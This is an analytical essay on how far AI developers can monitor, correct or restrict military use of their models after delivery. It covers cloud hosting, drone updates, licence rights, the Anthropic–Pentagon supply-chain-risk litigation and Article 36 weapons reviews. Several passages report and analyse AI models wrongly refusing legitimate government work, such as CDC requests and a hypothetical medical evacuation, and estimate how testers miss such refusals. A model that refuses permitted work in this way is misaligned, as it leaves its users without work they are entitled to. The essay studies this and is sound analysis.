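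OpenAI's confidence that its models can't power autonomous weapons depends heavily on keeping the models in the cloud. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a cloud model, so the restriction rules out one important use. It does less to stop a weapon with a dependable connection from using a model, or to stop a cloud model from preparing a target list that other software loads onto the weapon. For those uses, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

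A developer that can correct a service can also interrupt it. A classifier could mistake a medical evacuation request for a dangerous one and refuse it when a unit needs an answer, much as the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's requests. By OpenAI's account, the department accepted more technical control by OpenAI than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. It did so within days of accusing Anthropic of being able to change its model during operations.

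Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli defence ministry show how little a host may know even when it stores the data on its own computers. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the ministry had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms of service. Its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft admitted that these reviews couldn't cover software on the ministry's own machines or government cloud services the ministry bought from other companies.

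On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the unit was Unit 8200, the military surveillance agency. Israel's defence ministry intercepted the calls with its own resources, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI. This use was on Microsoft's own service, unlike the ones the May review had been unable to cover.

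Microsoft opened a second review nine days later, with the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, fifty days after the article appeared, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled a set of the unit's services, including some cloud storage and AI.

Smith wrote that Microsoft never opened the ministry's content during this review. Its investigators used the company's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. These included information on how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and on its use of AI services. Storage figures can show that a customer keeps an unusually large amount of data, but not that the data are phone calls. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information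 the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft therefore had the data on its machines but had promised not to look at it. It had good reason to promise this, because a hospital or a foreign government would be unlikely to store files with a company whose staff could search them whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But the promise left Microsoft dependent on journalists to find a forbidden use. Looking more closely at customers' data can also expose a company to legal risk, because it is harder to deny knowledge of something its own staff have seen.

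Once Microsoft decided to act, it could quickly stop some of its services and keep others running. It disabled specified subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. But it couldn't stop the surveillance itself. The Guardian's intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft also couldn't have corrected the surveillance software, since it said it had not created or provided such software for the ministry.

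American military contracts may also be harder for a supplier to leave than the standard commercial relationship Microsoft said it had with the Israeli ministry. Roland Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for AI companies' lawyers, that many US defence contracts require a contractor to keep working diligently while a dispute is unresolved, which commercial contracts seldom do. Stopping before the dispute is resolved could put the contractor in breach and damage the performance record that officials consult when they award new work.

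Trope thinks this may help explain how Google handled Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel its work on the project, but Google continued the work and later declined to seek follow-on contracts. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government violated the terms. It has published only parts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it could switch off the service as soon as it discovered a violation or would have to keep providing it until the dispute was settled.

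### Software on a weapon that rarely connects

A weapon in the field may have no cloud provider to collect its records or administrator to update it. Its logs are stored in its own memory. A reconnaissance drone that returns to base can bring back the images it recorded, the labels its software gave them and the version number of the model. A strike drone destroys its memory when it hits the target, so investigators have only what it transmitted beforehand. If its makers saved bandwidth by having it send the operator the picture without the software's labels and scores, nobody can later check why it chose one vehicle over another.

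The developer sees these records only if the unit sends them. In Ukraine, the defence ministry lets companies train models on combat footage through a secure platform. Developers can learn a great deal about the battlefield this way without receiving a log of what their own software did on a given flight. For example, a developer might have thousands of pictures of covered lorries but not know that its model had classified one as a military truck during a flight.

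Updates take longer to install when weapons such as drones are scattered. A technician may have to connect to each drone by cable, or the update may not install until the drone next reaches a network. Until every drone is updated, two in the same unit can run different versions. Commanders need to know which drones have the new version, and investigators need to know which version a particular drone was running at the time of a strike. The unit has to keep these records, because the developer knows only when it released the update.

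Before launch, a commander can stop the weapon by keeping it on the ground. After launch, calling it back requires a working radio link, which the enemy may be jamming. The designers can program the weapon to abandon an attack if it loses contact, but jamming would then easily defeat it, so a military customer may ask for one that continues the attack. The developer's main chance to influence this choice is before handover, while it is still writing the control software, because no later message can reach a drone that has lost its link.

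### Who is allowed to modify the software

An armed force that has a copy of a model may not have the right to change it. The software licence may let the customer run the program but not alter it or show it to another company. These limits matter most for models on military networks and weapons, where the armed force may have a copy it could modify. With a hosted service, permission to modify the model would be of little practical use because the customer has no copy.

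The US Department of Defense wants to be able to modify its AI systems with or without the companies that made them. In August 2025 it published a guide to help its contracting officers obtain the necessary rights. According to Trope, the technical data rights that the department usually seeks cover operating, maintaining and installing equipment, and training people to use it. They don't usually cover upgrading the equipment, which includes correcting and improving it.

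In the case of the mislabelled farm lorries, these usual rights would let the army run the recogniser, install it on new computers and teach operators to use it. Retraining the model on pictures of covered lorries would probably count as an upgrade, because it would change the model's parameters to correct and improve it. Even if the army had the model, the pictures and a capable engineer, it might still need the developer's permission to retrain the model.

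Different repairs also require different access and permissions. To change the threshold at which the software labels a vehicle as military, the army needs access to the settings. To add a warning to the operator's screen, its programmers need the source code and permission to alter it. To correct errors in the software's labels, they need the model's parameters, permission to retrain it, and the training and evaluation images.

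If the army can't do the work itself, it also needs the right to give these materials to another company. The developer has reason to refuse, because the other company may be a competitor and could learn how the developer built the model. But without that right, the army can use only the original developer for the repair, and the developer can set the price and timetable. Buyers call this vendor lock. It becomes a safety problem if the developer has gone out of business, assigned its engineers to other projects or fallen out with the government.

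Vendor lock was a problem before AI. Trope quotes a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, on weapons that the armed forces struggled to maintain as they wished because they lacked rights to technical data. These weapons included the F-22 fighter and the C-17 and C-130J transport aircraft. Weapons can stay in service for decades, so failing to buy a right at the start can cause problems for a long time. With AI, the armed forces may need such rights much sooner, since companies in Ukraine already retrain their models frequently.

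The more rights an armed force has to modify a model, the less control the developer generally has, and the developer may not even learn that the armed force has altered it. If the developer keeps those rights, it can help only if the armed force tells it what is going wrong. Civilians near the target are worst off when the armed force is not allowed to change the model and the developer cannot see that it needs changing.

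### What a slow correction costs

Suppose an army has 200 drones in daily service and discovers that their recognition software labels covered farm lorries as military trucks. The developer needs 21 days to retrain the model and get the new version approved. If every drone keeps flying with the old version until then, the army accumulates 4,200 drone-days of service with the fault (200 drones × 21 days).

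Approval doesn't put the new version on every drone. Suppose 120 of them receive it at once but the other 80 connect to the network only every ten days. If their connections are spread evenly over the ten days, these drones wait five days on average, which adds 80 × 5 = 400 drone-days. The whole calculation is:

exposure = all drones × days to approval + late drones × average extra wait

or 200 × 21 + 80 × 5 = 4,600 drone-days. If all 80 had connected just before the release, each would wait almost ten days, and the extra exposure would be nearly 800.

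If the fault produced one wrong "military" label in every 50 drone-days, 4,600 drone-days would produce about 92 of them. Operators might reject most of these, and some of the lorries might never be near an attack, so the number of drone-days doesn't measure harm. But the army doesn't know in advance which wrong label somebody will act on, so it has reason to reduce the total.

Approving the new version a week sooner would save 1,400 drone-days, more than better radio links would. If the 80 drones connected every day instead of every ten days, their average wait would fall to half a day and the army would save 360 drone-days. Shortening the tests to speed up approval is risky because an untested repair can introduce a worse fault into all 200 drones. It is safer to save time by preparing before anything goes wrong, for instance by keeping evaluation images ready and agreeing who will approve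 an urgent release.

The calculation also starts only on the day the army discovers the fault. If the drones had been flying with it for 30 days before then, they would have accumulated another 6,000 drone-days, more than in the entire repair period. A developer who could examine the labels every week might have found the fault much sooner, even without the power to change the software.

Suspending the faulty function reduces exposure far more than a faster repair does, and it doesn't require anyone to understand why the model makes the mistake. If an order to stop using the recogniser reaches every crew within a day, the exposure after discovery is at most 200 drone-days instead of 4,600. The repair can then take 21 days, or 40, without adding to the total. If the order can reach the drones only through the same network as the update, the 80 drones that update late still wait five days on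 average, and the total is about 520 drone-days. Telephoning their crews would be quicker.

Grounding all 200 drones for 21 days also deprives the army of 4,200 drone-days of service, and the soldiers who relied on them may be in greater danger. Commanders might also turn to artillery or older weapons that endanger more civilians than the faulty drones did. A narrower suspension may avoid much of this. If only 50 of the drones work over farmland, grounding those alone takes away 1,050 drone-days. The army could also keep the drones and their cameras in use but switch off the automatic labels and have people identify the trucks, which is safe only if enough trained people are available.

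The army can narrow the suspension only if it knows where the fault occurs. The developer can help with this long before it has a new version ready. Its engineers may be able to tell from the training images that the fault is limited to covered lorries, or warn that it probably affects covered ambulances as well. They could also have found the fault first, through another customer. They can pass this on without access to the drones, but they need to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to ground the drones the same day.

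If the latest update introduced the fault, the army may be able to reinstall the previous version, provided it kept a copy. If checking that version takes two days and the drones keep flying, the exposure is 200 × 2 + 80 × 5 = 800 drone-days. It is lower if crews stop using the recogniser while they wait. The old version will have its own weaknesses, including whatever the update was meant to fix, but the operators have used it before and may remember them.

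## Can developers keep a say over use by contract?

A developer that cannot monitor or change its software after transfer can still set conditions beforehand, usually in the usage policy that forms part of the contract. Anthropic insisted on keeping two conditions in its dealings with the Pentagon, and the resulting dispute has produced two court rulings with opposite outcomes.

### How a usage policy binds the user

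According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for Claude covers specified "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Anthropic wrote a looser version for Pentagon work than for ordinary customers. By January 2026, the Pentagon version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

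When software reaches an armed force through other companies, the developer depends on each contract in between to repeat its terms. If an integrator leaves them out, the armed force may not have agreed to them. In Claude's case, the companies whose platforms supply it to the department agreed to Anthropic's policy.

Suppose the company behind the truck recogniser knows from its own tests that covered farm lorries confuse the model. It writes into the contract that the army must not use the model over farmland until the company has retrained it. The army's lawyers read the clause, headquarters passes it on, and most units comply, but a unit that is short of reconnaissance uses the model over farmland anyway. Nothing alerts the company's engineers. If they hear about it months later from a journalist, the company can complain, withhold the next version or sue, but the model already on the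 army's computers keeps running, and the army may refuse to produce the flight records because they are secret.

The clause still helps somewhat. It gives a military lawyer who dislikes a proposed use grounds to object, and it gives an integrator that wants to keep its own supply of the model a reason to take the clause seriously. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove two clauses, which suggests it did not feel free to ignore them, though it also objected to them on principle.

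### The "any lawful use" requirement

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. He also set a target of having vendors' latest models in service within 30 days of public release.

Under such a provision, the department promises the developer only that it will obey laws that already bind it. The department's lawyers are the first to decide what those laws allow, based on facts the developer usually can't see.

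A model can also perform badly at a lawful use. International humanitarian law doesn't forbid flying a truck recogniser over farmland, so the company would have to drop the farmland clause in the example. It could put the same warning in the model card, but the army alone would decide whether to fly. A commander who ignored the warning might later struggle to show that the unit had taken feasible precautions. The 30-day target makes the developer's warnings more important, because testers with a month to approve a new model have less time to find its weaknesses themselves.

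### From negotiation to blacklist

For about two years the department accepted Anthropic's restrictions without treating them as a security problem. It granted the company its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

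Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft clauses by email through the winter. During those months, an Anthropic executive asked another vendor about a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

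On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

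Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

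Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review exclusions under section 4713. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but left the department free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing the department's AI purchases during a war.

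Lin made her decision final on 27 August, ruling that the government had exceeded its powers under section 3252, retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the section 4713 designation, which lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The designation doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

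On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which the court's full bench would reconsider the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the petition on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a short record to predict from. The designation stays in force while the petition is pending.

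### Why the courts could differ

The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
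| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Congress passed the law behind section 3252 after senators warned in 2010 that a globalised technology industry exposed the department to attacks on its networks. In its 2012 instructions, the department described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Lin ruled that Anthropic, which had openly refused a contract term, did not meet the definition.

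In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. They read "any person" in the definition at issue to include a loyal American company. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this manipulates the product's design to deny the user a function. They found that the definition doesn't require a bad motive. They had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic openly restricts Claude, they called the manipulation a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

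Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Lawyers often read lists this way. For instance, a rule against "forging, falsifying or otherwise altering" a company's accounts probably wouldn't apply to a bookkeeper who openly corrects a mistake, even though she alters them. In Henderson's view, Congress didn't mean the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

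The text supports the majority's reading. Congress had used "adversary" in the older law but chose "any person" in 2018. It also attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others don't all require malice. But the majority's reading is very broad. A supplier whose email program blocks certain attachments has also designed a product that denies the user a function. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

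On the majority's reading, the main limit on the law is that the secretary must first determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Section 3252 requires similar findings, and Lin saw nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make what it called a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. If courts defer this much, the requirement will rarely protect a supplier.

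The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the statutes doesn't explain why, since the First Amendment applies to both designations. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

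The difference arose partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, both announced in angry social media posts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about what the department and its contractors may use.

Lin also relied on the government's own argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a new model whatever the contract allowed. On that argument, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the supposed danger, which makes it harder to believe that the refusal to sign was the real reason for the ban.

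### Whether a trained refusal is control

The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, described Anthropic as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

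Both descriptions can be accurate, because Lin was describing the version already on the department's networks, while the majority was describing the training of the next one. A trained refusal is part of the delivered product, so the developer can't switch it on or off later. It works the same way whether or not the developer approves of the current war.

A speed limiter in a lorry works similarly. The manufacturer sets the limit before the sale but has no control over the driver afterwards. A model's limits are harder for a military buyer to check, though, because anyone can find a speed limiter with one fast drive, while a model's refusals depend on how it interprets each prompt. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the department to evaluate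 as it would hardware.

A simple calculation shows why that worry is reasonable. If a model wrongly refuses a fraction p of prompts, and testers try n prompts chosen independently at random from those it will meet in use, the chance that they see no wrong refusal is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the model wrongly refuses one prompt in 10,000, testers who try 2,000 prompts have about an 82 per cent chance of missing the problem. They would need to try about 30,000 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. A headquarters that sends 1,000 prompts a day would get a wrong refusal about once every ten days, perhaps during an operation. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on sensitive subjects, but they have to guess which subjects those are.

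The same calculation applies to every supplier's model. Lin recorded the government's concession that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had named two uses it would not permit. This gave the department a particular reason to expect refusals in those uses, and testers knew where to look for them.

The majority also wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The best-documented case involved the CDC, which was using the commercial version of Claude. It shows that built-in restrictions can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in an operation.

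Anthropic denied that it had a kill switch. The majority responded that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The department will want new versions, and Anthropic will shape each one before delivery. That gives a developer recurring influence, but only if the customer keeps taking new models. The court also didn't need to find any control after handover, because section 4713 covers manipulation of a product's design as well as its operation.

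Trained refusals also enforce a usage policy poorly, because the model, like a classifier, can respond only to the prompt and not to what its answer will lead to. A model trained to refuse every request that might contribute to an autonomous attack would also refuse much permitted intelligence work.

### Authority, reliability and expertise

In a democracy, the authority to wage war comes from elections. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". On this view, if the country wants to ban autonomous weapons or a particular kind of surveillance, Congress should ban it for everyone instead of leaving the decision to whichever company supplies the model.

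Suppliers' restrictions also add up. A command system might include models from five suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses. An officer using the whole system would have to obey all five lists, including clauses that a supplier wrote without knowing about the other four models. If two suppliers defined "autonomous" differently, somebody would have to resolve the difference before a mission.

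The department's practical worry is that a supplier might obstruct an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its prohibitions. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond. Thayer, a fellow at a think tank that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

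Anthropic disputes that it sought any such role. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, said under oath that it had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations apart from its usage policy. The clause Heck described would not have fully solved the commander's problem, because the department would still have promised not to use Claude in two kinds of operation, however urgent.

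Anthropic's best argument for the weapons prohibition is the one Amodei made to the department, that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In an email of 15 January he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from second-guessing the department about operations. A president's authority to order an attack doesn't make the model better at identifying targets, and a developer has usually seen its model fail in many more ways than a new customer has.

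Anthropic's expertise is a weaker justification for the surveillance prohibition. The company did raise a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and engineers have no special authority on what the law should be. Anthropic's freedom to refuse is a better justification. A company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong, as long as the customer can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

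The department had come to depend on Claude, so it could not replace it quickly. Such dependence makes a supplier's late refusal more dangerous than an early one. But Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in its terms from the start, and the department asked to change them. A supplier that added a prohibition after the customer had built its systems around the model would have a much weaker claim.

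A developer knows how its model fails in tests but may not know what other sensors, people or rules stand between an output and an attack. The department knows these things but has seen less of the model's behaviour. If a prohibition is based on the model's unreliability, the contract could specify joint tests that the model must pass before the prohibition lapses. That would take account of the developer's evidence without giving the developer a permanent say over military policy. It would not work for a prohibition based on conscience, because better test results would not resolve the objection.

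Some former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic against the department. Employees of OpenAI and Google did the same in their personal capacities.

### Terms that other companies accepted

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" within days but said its contract protected red lines closely resembling Anthropic's two prohibitions.

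The two companies defined the limits differently. Anthropic's terms forbade lethal autonomous warfare whether or not the law allowed it. The clause OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limit. But the limit still comes from the government's rules, and to claim a breach, OpenAI would have to show that the department had misread or broken them.

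OpenAI gave up a prohibition it had written itself but kept its safety training and, it says, safeguards that it operates. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of section 4713, a safeguard that blocks a request also denies the user a function. OpenAI's arrangement could therefore fall within the definition that covered Anthropic's, even though the department agreed to it. OpenAI is protected for now because the department has chosen not to treat its restrictions as a risk.

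Henderson worried about this discretion. She wrote that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Government-contracts lawyers likewise warn in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* that the law could now reach domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. The technology industry association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), criticises the ruling for increasing contractors' uncertainty.

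A supplier can still refuse the clause and sell to someone else, but the designation increases the business it loses by refusing. Anthropic lost its own work for the department and also the business of contractors who would have used Claude in their own work for the department. If a company instead signs and secretly trains the model to refuse the uses it objects to, it would give the department the hidden refusals the department says it fears. If the company discloses those refusals, the department can test for them and decide whether to buy the model, but the company could still be designated under the majority's reading.

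## Does a legal review before use still hold after the system changes?

Most states have a legal duty to examine a weapon before they use it, in addition to any conditions in the developer's contract. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires each state party to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The lawyers who carry out this weapons review base their answer on how they expect the weapon to behave, so it may no longer hold if the software later changes.

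### What a reviewer decides, and when

Britain, Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and India are not. The US armed forces have nonetheless reviewed their weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. States outside the treaty arguably need to review their weapons too, because a state that fields weapons without checking them can hardly be sure of obeying the rules on attacks that bind it even without the treaty.

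The duty to review applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a single review at the end is not enough. For autonomous weapons that need high-level approval, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. A state that buys a finished weapon abroad must also review it, since the seller's government may have signed different treaties.

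The reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as the ban on blinding lasers does. General rules also forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The review of a rifle can mostly stop there, because the soldier does the aiming. When software recognises the targets, the reviewer also has to consider whether a commander could use the weapon while following the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

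The reviewer considers normal or expected use and doesn't have to foresee every misuse. Reviewers often attach conditions to their approval. A reviewer might approve the truck recogniser for main roads near the front if an operator confirms each target. Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews or the conditions, and few do, so the developer may never learn which conditions its software has to satisfy.

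### What the reviewer needs from the developer

A lawyer reviewing a rifle can watch somebody fire it, but to review recognition software, the lawyer needs to know how often it labels civilian vehicles as military, and in what terrain, season and weather the developer measured this. The lawyer also needs to know what the training images left out, what the software does when the picture is poor or the radio link fails, and whether any part of it changes during use. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because it can rise even as the software mislabels more civilian vehicles.

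The amount of evidence matters as well. If a recogniser makes no mistakes on n civilian vehicles chosen at random, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below

3 / n

If the system makes no errors in a test on 300 civilian vehicles, the result supports a claim that its error rate is below 1 per cent. Supporting a claim of below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 vehicles, again with no errors. These results apply only to the version tested and to traffic like that in the test, so testers have to measure the rate again after retraining.

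The American directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. In a line-by-line annotation, Scharre (2023) notes that this language is new since the 2012 version and connects it with the rise of deep learning, whose workings are often hard to explain. But the directive binds the department, not its suppliers, so a reviewer can insist on seeing the developer's test data only if the contract provides for it. The British standard conditions omit training data and evaluation datasets, which shows how easily a buyer can fail to secure such access.

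### Where decision-support software falls

A program that summarises intelligence reports is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so whether Article 36 covers it depends on the meaning of "means or method of warfare". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only things that apply force and ways of applying it, which excludes planning software. On a broader reading, a tool that produces target lists is part of how an army attacks, so a state should review it even though a person approves each strike.

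The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better. If a target list contains forty farm lorries, the danger to the drivers is much the same whether the list came from a program at headquarters or from a chip in the drone. But the broader reading has no obvious limit, since fuel planning and weather forecasts also contribute to attacks. A workable limit is to cover only software that identifies what to attack or estimates who will be harmed. That would include a target-nomination tool and a program that counts bystanders, but not one that schedules fuel deliveries.

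American policy mostly follows the narrow reading. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. Yet decision-support tools may be taking on a larger role in targeting. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If tools begin to initiate actions, it will be harder to argue that they only inform the people who conduct the attack.

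### Why a change can undo the review

A reviewer approves a weapon on evidence of how it is expected to behave. A weapon that learns in use changes its behaviour after the approval, so the approval may rest on evidence that no longer describes the weapon.

A reviewer doesn't certify an exact error rate, and many changes to the system don't alter the legal conclusion. If the recognition software gets better at finding trucks under trees without making more mistakes about civilian ones, the original approval still holds. The approval no longer holds when a change affects something the reviewer relied on, such as how often the software wrongly labels something as military or the fact that the weapon attacks only vehicles.

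The argument also applies to changes other than learning in use. Retraining changes a system's behaviour, although it produces a new version that somebody can stop and examine. Drift, a change in the conditions in which the system operates, can undermine a review even if the software stays the same. For example, a lawyer's approval of a frozen recogniser for empty roads near the front does not cover its use on farmland at harvest.

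One response is to review the learning process itself and the limits on how much it can change the system. The toy model described earlier has one parameter, the score for a tarpaulin, which starts at 0.5 and falls by a tenth of its value with each report of a civilian lorry. The designers could lock that parameter between 0.4 and 0.6. The model would then accept two reports, which lower the score to 0.405, and reject a third, which would lower it to about 0.36. Testers could examine the model at 0.4 and at 0.6, and the lawyer would know the worst results that learning could produce.

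This doesn't scale, because ten parameters with an upper and a lower limit each have 1,024 combinations of extremes, thirty have more than a billion, and a real network has millions of parameters. The designers would have to limit the system's behaviour rather than its parameters, for example by confining it to certain areas and target types, and then enforce those limits while it operates. The lawyer would also have to predict what data the system will learn from, some of which the enemy chooses.

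Another reply is to review the weapon again after certain defined changes. This works for retraining, where a person releases each version, but works poorly for systems that learn in use, because a change may have no release date and the system may change again before the lawyer finishes. Even with retraining, if a company releases a version every week and each review takes ten days, a single legal team faces 520 days of work a year. The team would need to settle most updates quickly and save full reviews for the few that raise a new legal question.

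The simplest response is to forbid systems from learning while in use, so that the army knows which version it has reviewed. The army would lose little now, because the documented systems are already retrained away from operations, but it might lose more in future if an enemy changed its decoys faster than a central team could respond. The ban would also have to cover more than parameter changes, because a weapon with frozen parameters could still build up a memory in the field, which would change its behaviour.

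On present evidence, the best approach for weapons that can kill people is to forbid learning during use and review defined changes. Reviewing the learning process is more promising where mistakes do little harm, such as in a system that learns to filter noise from its own sensor and plays no part in choosing targets.

### The American rule on modified weapons

Directive 3000.09 covers modifications, which Article 36 doesn't mention. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding. A modified weapon must go through both steps again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so as to "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

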